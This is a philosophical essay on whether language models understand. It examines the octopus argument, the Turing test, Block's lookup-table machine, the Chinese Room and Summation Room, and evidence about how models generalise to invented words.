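The sceptic's most common short argument also has a linking premise, which is that whatever only predicts words can't understand. The other premise is that the system only predicts words, and the conclusion is that the system can't understand.

The word "only" is ambiguous here. It may mean that developers trained the system on nothing but prediction. This is true of the first stage of a language model's training, but it doesn't follow that the system can do nothing else. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it has produced animals that can see, remember and plan. "Only" could also mean that nothing that goes on inside the system could count as understanding, but that is the point in dispute, so the argument begs the question. *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly traces this style of argument to misconceptions about how optimisation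 works.

Floridi and colleagues give a more careful version. They say that a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation in its training text. On their account, it has no explicit representation of meaning or truth and doesn't consult a model of the world. Its answers resemble reasoning because people put reasoning into the text it learned from. This rival explanation works well for a fact that thousands of web pages repeat, but less well for a question that nobody has asked before, because no continuation is the most common. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers think language models develop an implicit model of the world.

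Floridi and colleagues use an example to show that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level of description. Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to an outsider but follow a strict rule for anyone who sees the coin. By the same reasoning, "it samples from a probability distribution over words" can be a true description of a language model without being the only true one, so it can't settle whether the model understands, acts or has free will.

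Sceptics can also change the meaning of "understand" partway through an argument, from a rich sense to a modest one, the reverse of the change that can occur in Hinton's argument. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, points out that people who deny that AI can really think usually go on to draw practical conclusions, such as that it will never discover anything new or cope with a case it hasn't seen. If they deny thinking because they believe machines lack experience, those conclusions don't follow, since an absence of feeling needn't limit what a system can do.

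### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use a famous thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to get across. *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use *e* to convey *i*. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window opened, which is something outside language. Bender and Koller argue that text supplies only the *e* in each pair.

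In the story, A and B are English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Bender and Koller expect O's success to depend on what A writes about. O could probably manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, and replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered similar messages that way. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Bender and Koller say O would fail if a bear were chasing A and she begged for help in making a weapon from a couple of sticks.

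They also gave the bear prompt to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One reply was to punch the bear and run to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", they got seven, six, ten and five, and one reply that gave no number. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

The prediction about arithmetic failed quickly. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that even GPT-3, which came out in the same year as the octopus thought experiment, could solve maths problems like those in school exams, and that later models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Current chatbots can also give usable advice about bears and suggest improvements to a catapult.

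A defender can reply that these chatbots are not pure language models. Their developers also train them on ranked answers and often on images, and Bender and Koller exempted systems with such extra sources of information. This answers the objection based on the chatbots of 2026, but it does less to defend the claim about sums, because the right answer to "three plus five" appears in ordinary text. Bender and Koller discuss a similar case, a collection of computer code that includes tests pairing inputs with correct outputs. They accept that such tests give a learner some grounding beyond form if its developers have equipped it to recognise them. But ordinary writing is also full of questions with answers and plans with outcomes. Either these count as grounding, in which case hardly any large collection of text is pure form and the argument applies to almost nothing, or they don't, and the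 failed prediction is evidence against the argument.

The octopus, O, also learns only from the conversation of two castaways, who are unlikely to have discussed bears very often. The web contains hunters' stories, safety leaflets and arguments about both. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference, since O can listen for as long as he likes, but the variety of the text may matter more than its quantity.

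They also argued that to keep up the deception without learning meaning, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This assumes that memorisation is the only alternative to learning meaning as they define it. O might instead build a model of how ropes, sticks and weights behave from what A and B write about them, without ever seeing any. Hinton's "only way" also leaves out possible alternatives.

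Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". This comes close to Hinton's premise, because if every system that lacks meaning fails such a test, then any system that passes has meaning. A sceptic who accepts the claim and then sees a text-only system pass must either grant that it has learned meaning or withdraw the claim. For example, Bender and Koller wrote that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as one trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that their argument might then imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

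The part of the argument about reference is harder to test. Bender and Koller say that O couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports related evidence. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a vision model does the same for pictures. Researchers can map the word embeddings onto the picture embeddings accurately enough to find the right visual concept from text alone. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure of the visible world. But if the researchers need matched words and pictures to set up the mapping, Bender and Koller can say that those pairs supplied the connection between words and objects.

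*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some philosophers answer the octopus thought experiment by appealing to a match between relations inside the model and relations in the world. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the verdict depends on the kind of meaning involved. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A model trained on text may capture something like sense even if it has no access to reference.

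In lecture slides with a 2023 update, Bender still concludes that O did not learn to communicate because O did not learn meaning. If "meaning" is taken in her sense, no number of good answers about bears would refute this. But the claim then no longer predicts bad answers, and the story first made it persuasive by predicting them.

### When is it fair to raise the standard?

When a machine passes a test, sceptics often ask for something harder, and their opponents call this moving the goalposts. A small study of philosophers shows that it can be difficult to tell whether the complaint is fair.

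Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025. They also had the participants rate philosophical answers without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. In the interviews, the participants first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and then doubted on principle that it could think philosophically. They granted that it was good at formal logic and reproducing knowledge.

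The team published a later version in 2026, which Weinberg discusses in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026). The later version reports that as the participants came to recognise what AI could do, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuine philosophy. In the blind ratings, however, they credited the AI with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. The earlier version had listed originality among the shortcomings they found. Weinberg suggests that the philosophers may have changed their standards so that the AI would fall short. The researchers prefer the explanation that the study led the philosophers to think harder about what philosophy is, and Weinberg wonders whether it was a little of both.

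Sixteen people are too few to show how philosophers in general behave, but the case helps to distinguish the two possibilities. Raising the standard is a correction when the success has exposed a fault in the old test. If the tumour system passes by reading a scanner mark, its developers are right to demand a test on images from another hospital. They would have wanted that test from the start had they known about the mark, and they would also distrust a doctor who used it to diagnose tumours.

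Replacing a test is an evasion when the only thing wrong with the old one is that a machine passed it. Suppose a philosopher rates an anonymous answer as original, learns that an AI wrote it, and then says that AI is incapable of originality. The philosopher can say that the rating was a mistake, or that something that doesn't think originally can still produce an original answer. Either reply might be right, but it should also affect how the philosopher judges anonymous answers by people.

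One boundary the participants drew was a willingness to question one's own concepts. Readers can look for this in a written answer, so a blind test could include it. Another was bodily experience, which no written answer can establish. Someone may have good reasons to require bodily experience, but they should then not treat written answers, good or bad, as the test.

It also helps to say beforehand what result would count against one's view. Bender and Koller did this in 2020 when they published their examples of an addition problem and a bear attack, so we can now say which of their predictions failed.

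## Can a system respond sensibly to anything and understand nothing?

Critics of the linking premise need an example of a system that handles new inputs as people do but understands nothing. Philosophers have mostly looked for one in conversation, where people can say almost anything and a suitable reply depends on what they have said. The two best-known candidates are a machine that stores every reply in advance and a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book.

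### Conversation as a test of mind

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes granted that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched. He denied that it could arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He argued that reason is an instrument that works in any situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He thought it impossible in practice for one machine to contain enough of these arrangements.

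Ada Lovelace raised a different doubt in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of all machines, a good answer from one is evidence of its programmer's understanding, not its own.

The mathematician Alan Turing answered both doubts in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that he considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly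 after five minutes. He thought success was enough to show that a machine thinks, but not necessary, because a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours. Abramson, in *The Turing Test*, a review of an anthology on the subject, suggests that Descartes might have agreed that success is enough, though Descartes expected every machine to fail.

Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine searching questions about a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests a winter's day, the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that even a sceptic would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it kept up answers like these. He answered the objection that it might still lack consciousness by saying that we can't observe other people's thoughts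 either, and that we normally follow the polite convention that everyone thinks.

Turing answered Lovelace partly by saying that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out all the consequences of his instructions. He also proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, because he estimated that writing a program good enough for the game would take about sixty people fifty years. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) says that present machines can pass the test, but points out that Turing expected machines that passed to imitate the development of the human brain, which uses little energy, and to grow up much as children do.

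Whether passing the Turing test would show that a machine is intelligent depends on what kind of thing intelligence is. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) says that Turing's critics think of intelligence as being like a cold, while his supporters think of it as being like fluency in Italian. Peter can show every symptom of a cold without having the germ, if he is faking to get out of school. But if Pietro has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency. The supporters' view is a version of the constitutive claim in which the performance is conversation.

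### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block improves that claim before trying to refute it. He first removes the human judge, because people are easy to fool. For example, a program of about 200 lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

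Block therefore supposes, as a concession to the other side, that someone can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He also considers what a system can do rather than what it tends to do, so that a paralysed person, or a clever one who pretends to be stupid, still counts as intelligent. On the resulting view, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, intelligence in conversation is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". A system that can answer only the questions it happens to be asked doesn't qualify. Block counts any thought or reason at all as intelligence, so a machine without intelligence would understand nothing.

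His argument against this conception has six steps.

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, although enormous.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one of the parties types is sensible. A large enough team could in principle list them all, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, it finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and types the fourth sentence. It continues in this way for the hour.
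4. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, so it is intelligent according to the neo-Turing Test conception.
5. But all it does is search a list, and in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its responses.

In a comment posted online, NedBlock (2010) explains that the programmers write a reply to every string of letters that anyone could type in the time available. They therefore don't need to foresee every idea a judge might have, and some of the strings will describe inventions that nobody has yet thought of.

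Block's conclusion, which he calls psychologism, allows that intelligent beings may work differently from people. If we traded with Martians and enjoyed their films, then found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours, he thinks it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only processing as elementary as the machine's.

A critic might say that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at chess at the same time and plays brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops thinking of Jones as a genius, without changing what they mean by the word. Block adds that copying isn't the real fault, because his machine would still only be looking things up if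 its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with nobody to copy.

### Stored replies and learned ones

Block rejects the objection that his reasoning would count against every machine because people design them all. If his machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of that exact pun as a reply to that exact conversation. But if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if their parents' efforts did much to produce it. Turing's answer to Lovelace is similar.

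The reply limits what Block's case shows. The developers of a language model don't write its replies, so he can't dismiss the model by saying that they did the thinking. His machine also never generalises in the sense used here, because everything the judge could type is already on its list and so no input is new to it. The machine is a counterexample to the claim that responding sensibly to any input requires understanding, but not to the claim that responding sensibly to new inputs does.

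Two systems could give identical replies to every question, one by working them out and the other by retrieving them, but only the first would be generalising. Whether an input is new depends on the system's history, so anyone who judges a system by whether it generalises is already considering more than its behaviour.

Block also describes devices that would escape this restriction. One computes the path of every particle in your body to find out what you would type next. Others do the same with your brain cells or your psychological processes. These devices store no replies and could deal with remarks that nobody had prepared for, but Block says they arguably don't think. Even when the first device typed what you would type while doing philosophy, it would be calculating the paths of particles, not doing philosophy. If he were right, a system could generalise as widely as a person and understand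 nothing. But he admits that his argument here is incomplete, and according to Shieber he later said that the claim went too far.

The lookup table is therefore his strongest example, and it is relevant to a trained system to the extent that the system retrieves stored replies.

### How long could a table keep talking?

Suppose that a judge chooses from ten possible sentences at each of 80 turns. Each turn multiplies the number of possible conversations by ten, so the table needs stored replies for 10⁸⁰ conversations, about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real judges have far more than ten things to say. For an hour's test, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences at each of 100 turns, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) calculates that the table would have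 about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries.

Shieber turns the calculation round and asks how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. If the judge's remarks carry *b* bits of information, there are about 2ᵇ typical series of remarks to prepare for. A store of *S* bits can cover them only if 2ᵇ is no larger than *S*, which means that

*b* ≤ log₂ *S*

In 2007 he used 10²⁰⁰ bits as a generous limit on what the universe could store, which makes *b* about 664. English carries roughly five bits a word and people speak about 200 words a minute, so the table would cover only 40 seconds of conversation. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the table would cover only about four minutes.

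Most of the universe is also too far away to store usable replies, because a reply has to reach the judge before the conversation ends and no signal travels faster than light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, allows for this and finds that the limit falls to about 27 seconds. It falls to 18 seconds under a stricter physical law, which ties the information a region can hold to its surface area. A store one mile in radius holding a terabit per cubic centimetre could cover 5.6 seconds of conversation.

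The same calculation applies to a trained system. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights would have 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of storage, so *b* is about 44. As a pure lookup table, it could cover all typical remarks of up to nine words. If it converses sensibly for an hour on topics the judge chooses, it can't be doing so the way Block's machine does.

Block accepts that his machine may be impossible to build, but he needs it only to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. He argues that a claim about what intelligence is should hold in every possible case, including worlds where matter can store unlimited information. He also suggested that our own world might be one of them, but Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides.

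The strength of this reply depends on which claim is at issue. If the claim is that understanding *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, a machine that has the capacity without understanding would refute it, even if the machine is merely possible. Shieber grants Block this point. But if the claim is that sensible responses are evidence of understanding, it concerns what probably explains the answers of machines in this universe, and a table that no one could build is not a serious rival explanation. McDermott mentions that the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing as making a claim only about the actual world, which Block's machine would not refute.

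### What a judge can learn from outside

However, a judge hears only a few conversations, and a fairly small lookup table could cover them if its makers guessed them correctly. Sloman warned that no finite set of tests can establish that a lookup table would succeed on a wider range. He extended this warning, to a lesser degree, to more flexible programs.

Shieber accepts that tests can't give a logical guarantee, but thinks they can give something almost as good. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots moved around, and asks him which network it came from. If the networks differ and Peter can tell them apart, he will always be right. If they have the same structure, the drawing fits both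 and he can only guess. A guesser would get 20 in a row right about once in a million attempts, so 20 correct answers should convince Victoria, although they aren't a proof in the ordinary sense.

A conversation test can work in a similar way. Suppose that a system can respond sensibly to less than half of all possible series of remarks, and that a judge tries it on *k* of them, which she picks at random. The chance that it does well on at least three-quarters of her sample is less than

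*e*^(−*k*/16)

For 100 trials this is about one in 500, and for 1,000 trials about one in 10²⁷. A system that passes 1,000 such trials can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all the possibilities. If the trials last a minute or more, no physically possible table could cover that many. So the judge learns, without opening the system, that it isn't relying on storage alone.

This answers Sloman only for the kind of remarks the judge samples. If she samples small talk and users later ask for legal advice, the calculation no longer applies. Real judges also don't pick at random from all possible remarks, although Shieber points out that a judge who adapts her questions to earlier answers may expose a weak system sooner.

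He also notes that the proof convinces only the person who conducts it. Someone who reads the transcript can't know whether the judge kept to subjects she knew the program handled well, so published conversations with a chatbot are much weaker evidence than one's own. The test also fails if the system can secretly pass the questions on to a person, as Jones passed on the grandmasters' moves.

### Could the table be intelligent after all?

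Most people who hear Block's argument agree that his machine understands nothing. McDermott thinks they agree too quickly, because they picture a clerk looking things up and ask what the clerk understands. He asks instead where the machine's table of replies came from. If a vast team of scriptwriters composed it, the judge is in effect talking to them after a delay, and the machine shouldn't be allowed to take the test. But a program could also have produced the table.

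Suppose, as many cognitive scientists do, that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, except perhaps her conscious experience. The program repeats a cycle of reading a remark, working out a reply and updating its memory. Compilers, the software that prepares programs to run, sometimes speed up a cycle by writing out each repetition separately. If a compiler did this for every turn of an hour's conversation and every possible remark, the result would be Block's table, a long series of instructions such as "if the judge types this, and then this, print that". Each change the compiler makes is automatic and leaves the replies the same, so McDermott asks at what point the intelligence disappears. He concludes that we can't dismiss the table without further argument.

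The question is awkward for Block, but small changes can add up to a real difference even when there is no sharp boundary. Suppose someone runs the falling-object formula for every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds, stores the 1,000 answers and deletes the formula. For those times, the new table gives the same answers as EQUATION did. But to make it work on the Moon, where gravity is weaker, they would have to replace all 1,000 entries, whereas EQUATION needed a change to only one number. On a model-based account of understanding, losing the formula's structure matters even if no question in the original test reveals the loss. On an ability-based account, it matters only if the system could have used that structure to do something the table can't.

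In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism. The machine's behaviour differs from a person's in at least one way, since a table built for an hour-long conversation has no reply in the sixty-first minute. Block replies to a similar point that people have limits too, because nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A critic can answer that death and boredom stop people, whereas the table runs out of entries. But to explain why that difference matters, the critic has to refer to what goes on inside people and tables, which supports Block's claim that inner processes matter to intelligence.

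### The Chinese Room and the Summation Room

In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagines himself in a room with a large book. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He uses the book to look up which characters to write in reply, going only by the characters' shapes. The people outside can't tell his replies from a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can never be enough for understanding. His conclusion would cover any program, including one that had learned from examples and coped well with new ones, whereas Block objects only to trivial processing.

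Computer scientists usually respond with the systems reply. They argue that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man and book understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the book and threw it away, he would be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) argues that whether Searle would learn Chinese by memorising the book depends on what is in it. Some books would teach him Chinese, such as one that explains how to translate each message into English, compose an answer and translate it back. This example doesn't help defenders of AI, because the book relies on the English that Searle already understands. But it shows that we can't assume he would learn nothing from memorising a book that produces sensible replies. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese conversation would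 have to contain, Levesque turns to a simpler task.

In Hector Levesque's Summation Room, a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. He could use a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. He goes to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and so on until he reaches an entry giving the sum. He produces correct sums without adding, just as Searle imagined producing Chinese without understanding it. But the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. A shorter edition with 10²⁰ entries would be close to the limit of present storage, and the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be one in 10¹⁸⁰.

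A second book is the size of a pamphlet. It has a small table that gives the sum of any two single digits, and instructions for working through the columns from right to left. If a column contains 7, 8 and 6, the man looks up 7 and 8 to get 15, combines this with 6 to get 21, writes down 1 and carries 2 to the next column. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises this book has learned to add, even if they don't realise they are adding and have never heard of numbers.

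According to Levesque, the important difference between the two books is that the adding method extends to longer lists with hardly any change, while the giant book needs ten billion times as many entries for each new number on the list. The size of the digit table doesn't matter, because a man with a better memory could learn the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers and work two columns at a time, and he would still be adding. Levesque concludes that if the answers can't all be stored, the only way to get the sums right is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, which is what we call adding. The method needn't be the one taught in schools. In 1962 mathematicians published a way of multiplying long numbers that looks very unlike the school method and takes far fewer steps, but it is clearly still multiplication.

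Levesque then argues that Searle has to show why anyone should believe a man could fake an unlimited conversation in Chinese if he can't fake a twelve-digit answer to a list that fits on one page.

One reason is that a sum has exactly one right answer. Suppose a clerk replies "about a hundred billion" to every list. If all ten-digit strings are equally likely, including those that begin with zeros, the average sum is close to a hundred billion, and the clerk will be within 25% of the right answer about 95% of the time. A judge who accepted rough answers would pass him even though he hadn't looked at the numbers. Many remarks in conversation allow a wide range of acceptable replies, which is how Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program could keep a conversation going with simple rules. So the argument from sums rules out fakery much better where a judge can check for exact answers, as in arithmetic,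 computer code or a precise question about a story, than where a vague reply will do.

Another reason is that adding is different from understanding. Levesque's man can add, but if he doesn't know that the marks stand for quantities, he can't tell whether he has enough money for the shopping. Searle can accept everything about the pamphlet and still say that a compact rule book would let him carry on a conversation in Chinese without any idea of what the characters mean. To answer him, a defender of the systems reply has to show both that the book must be compact and that the processes it describes connect the characters with the things they are about, or else that no such connection is necessary for understanding.

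### Methods smaller than a table

Many programs are possible between Block's table and a mind. McDermott imagines a judge who says her name is Pradeep and that she will ask about it later. A full table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer could replace all these branches with one storage slot that holds whatever follows "My name is" and returns it on request. This rule takes up almost no space and works for names the programmer has never heard. It generalises in a small way, but it would be odd to say the program understands what a name is.

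Block thought that a small set of stored conversations plus enough devices of this kind might match an ordinary, easily bored person for an hour. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to do this, and that simple chatbots built on such tricks are easy to expose. Building a program that could handle grammar, changes of topic and what the judge already knew would require solving the main research problems of AI, and calling its methods tricks would be misleading.

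Compactness therefore rules out the table but leaves several other explanations, including shortcuts such as the scanner-mark rule. Shieber claims only to have removed Block's objection to the Turing test, and allows that another might succeed. Even if a system must be compact to understand, concluding that a compact system understands would be affirming the consequent.

Suppose the judge says that she was joking, that Pradeep is her brother and that her own name is Anita. The one-slot program may go on calling her Pradeep. Its programmer can add rules for corrections, jokes and relatives, and the program will pass more tests while remaining far smaller than a table. At some stage these additions might amount to a model of who is who in the conversation, or they might remain separate rules that fail at the next unexpected turn, and the judge can't tell which from the program's size.

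## Does generalising as people do require working as people do?

Step 1 of the argument from generalisation is that a system handles new inputs *as people do*, which is more than handling them correctly. The difference matters because examples rarely settle what the answer to a new input should be. When a person and a machine continue the same examples in the same way, even though many other continuations would fit, their agreement can seem to show that they think alike.

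### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a learner sees that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, and has to say what goes with 4. Most people say 8, because they have the rule *y* = 2*x* in mind. But another rule fits the examples equally well:

*y* = 2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

The added product is zero when *x* is 1, 2 or 3, so the two rules agree on every example. When *x* is 4, the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 and the answer is 14. If we first multiply the product by some other number, we can make the answer anything we like. Philosophers say that the examples underdetermine the rule.

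In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that simplicity can depend on the words we start with, so the obvious reply, that 2*x* is simpler, may hold only for our vocabulary. He invented the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The first one examined afterwards will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman answered that people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He thought we rely on "green" out of habit, because people have long used it to make predictions.

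Saul Kripke applied a similar puzzle to arithmetic in 1982. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. When asked for 68 + 57, you say 125. A sceptic says that you have always meant quus by "plus", so you should say 5, and none of your past answers proves the sceptic wrong. The sceptic also argues that looking inside your head wouldn't help, because brains and machines can malfunction, and we can't call something a malfunction unless we already know which rule it was meant to follow. Few people accept the sceptic's conclusion that there is no fact about what you meant. But the puzzle shows that underdetermination affects people as well as machines, since we conclude that other people mean addition after seeing them do a limited number of sums.

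The same choice arises in machine learning. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe training as picking one function from a set of candidates. If the set is very flexible, moving a single data point can change which candidate fits best, and a good fit to the training data may be misleading. A deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit it very well and then fail on new data.

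The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this point. In the version that Ilievski and colleagues cite, all statistical learners without prior knowledge generalise equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a learner has to label five objects 0 or 1 and has seen the labels of three. The other two labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If all four are equally likely, any pair of guesses gets one label right on average, so no learner does better than one that always guesses 0. A learner can beat this average only if some problems are more likely than others and it favours labels that fit the more likely ones.

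Such a preference among continuations that fit the data is called a bias, which here does not imply unfairness. When a person and a machine both answer 8, they share a bias.

### What could explain a shared bias?

A machine may generalise as people do because it shares a mechanism with them, but there are other possible explanations. A sundial and a quartz watch work differently but agree because both track the time of day. Two systems may likewise make the same predictions about falling objects because few other predictions fit the facts. A machine may also have learned the bias from people. A language model has read many texts in which someone continues a series, so it could learn to prefer 8 whatever its inner workings.

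Agreement is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism when the subject matter doesn't determine the answer and the machine hasn't seen how people answer. Shared mistakes can also be more informative than shared successes, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. A teacher learns little when two students both get a sum right, but suspects copying if both give the same strange wrong answer. A machine trained on human writing could also have copied its mistakes from people, rather than made them the way people do.

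Shared concepts are easier to establish than a shared mechanism. Someone who adds on paper and someone who uses an abacus both have the concept of addition, even though they follow different steps. To show that a machine has a human concept, we would want it to agree with people across a wide range of cases, including odd ones, but it wouldn't need to reach its answers the way people do.

### Invented words

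Invented words are useful for testing generalisation because nobody can have memorised how to use them. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a made-up creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to complete the sentence "Now there are two …". Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* that the answer "wugs" suggested a child had an internal rule for forming plurals and hadn't just learned them by rote. However, the rule seems to have been incomplete. Nearly all of Berko's older children could say "glasses", but fewer than half gave "tasses" as the plural of "tass".

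A child could also reach "wugs" without a rule, by thinking of similar words such as "bug" and "rug" and copying their plurals. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) point out that rules and analogies give the same answers wherever a pattern is regular. So they studied a pattern that varies, the choice between *-ity* and *-ness* when English speakers turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but those in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either.

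The team made up 50 adjectives with each ending, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked which noun the language model GPT-J gave a higher probability. They compared its choices with those of two simple programs fitted to the same training text, one that works out rules and one that goes by similarity to stored words. For the regular endings, both programs matched GPT-J equally well. The best version of the similarity program matched GPT-J's choices 70% of the time for *-ous* and 69% for *-ive*, while the best version of the rule program matched 66% for both. The similarity program's lead is narrow, but another result supports it. GPT-J was more confident about real nouns that were common in its training text than about rare ones, even when the ending was regular, whereas a rule would treat common and rare words alike.

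People may also rely on analogy here, but their choices differed from the language models'. In the journal version of the study, 22 native English speakers judged the invented adjectives. A similarity program that counted each known word once matched the majority's choice for 76% of the *-ive* adjectives and 64% of the *-ous* ones. GPT-J matched it for 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, a much larger model, for 44% and 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

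The researchers attribute this to the models giving extra weight to words that occur often. In the case of "pepulative", the training text contains 88 nouns ending in *-lativity* and 27 ending in *-lativeness*, which favours "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26, and GPT-J chose "pepulativeness". If this explanation is right, two systems can use the same general method and still generalise differently because they count different things.

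Two groups can also score equally well overall but do worst on different things. Pantelidou and colleagues asked 160 adults and six language models for the plurals of invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Without BERT, an older model that failed almost everything, people and models did not differ significantly overall. But people did worst in English, at 85%, while the models did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four. The researchers infer that the models' accuracy depends mainly on how much text is available in a language, but four languages are too few to establish this. The invented words were made by changing the first consonant of real words, so a model given "bocket" only had to adapt "pockets".

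In an experiment with Spanish verbs, networks outscored people but still generalised differently from them. In verbs such as *poner* ("to put"), the "I" form *pongo* shares its stem with the subjunctive forms used for wishes and doubts, such as *ponga*, but not with other ordinary present forms, such as *pones*. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of small network on real verbs, then tested the networks on 15 invented verbs that 107 Spanish speakers had completed in an earlier experiment (*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*).

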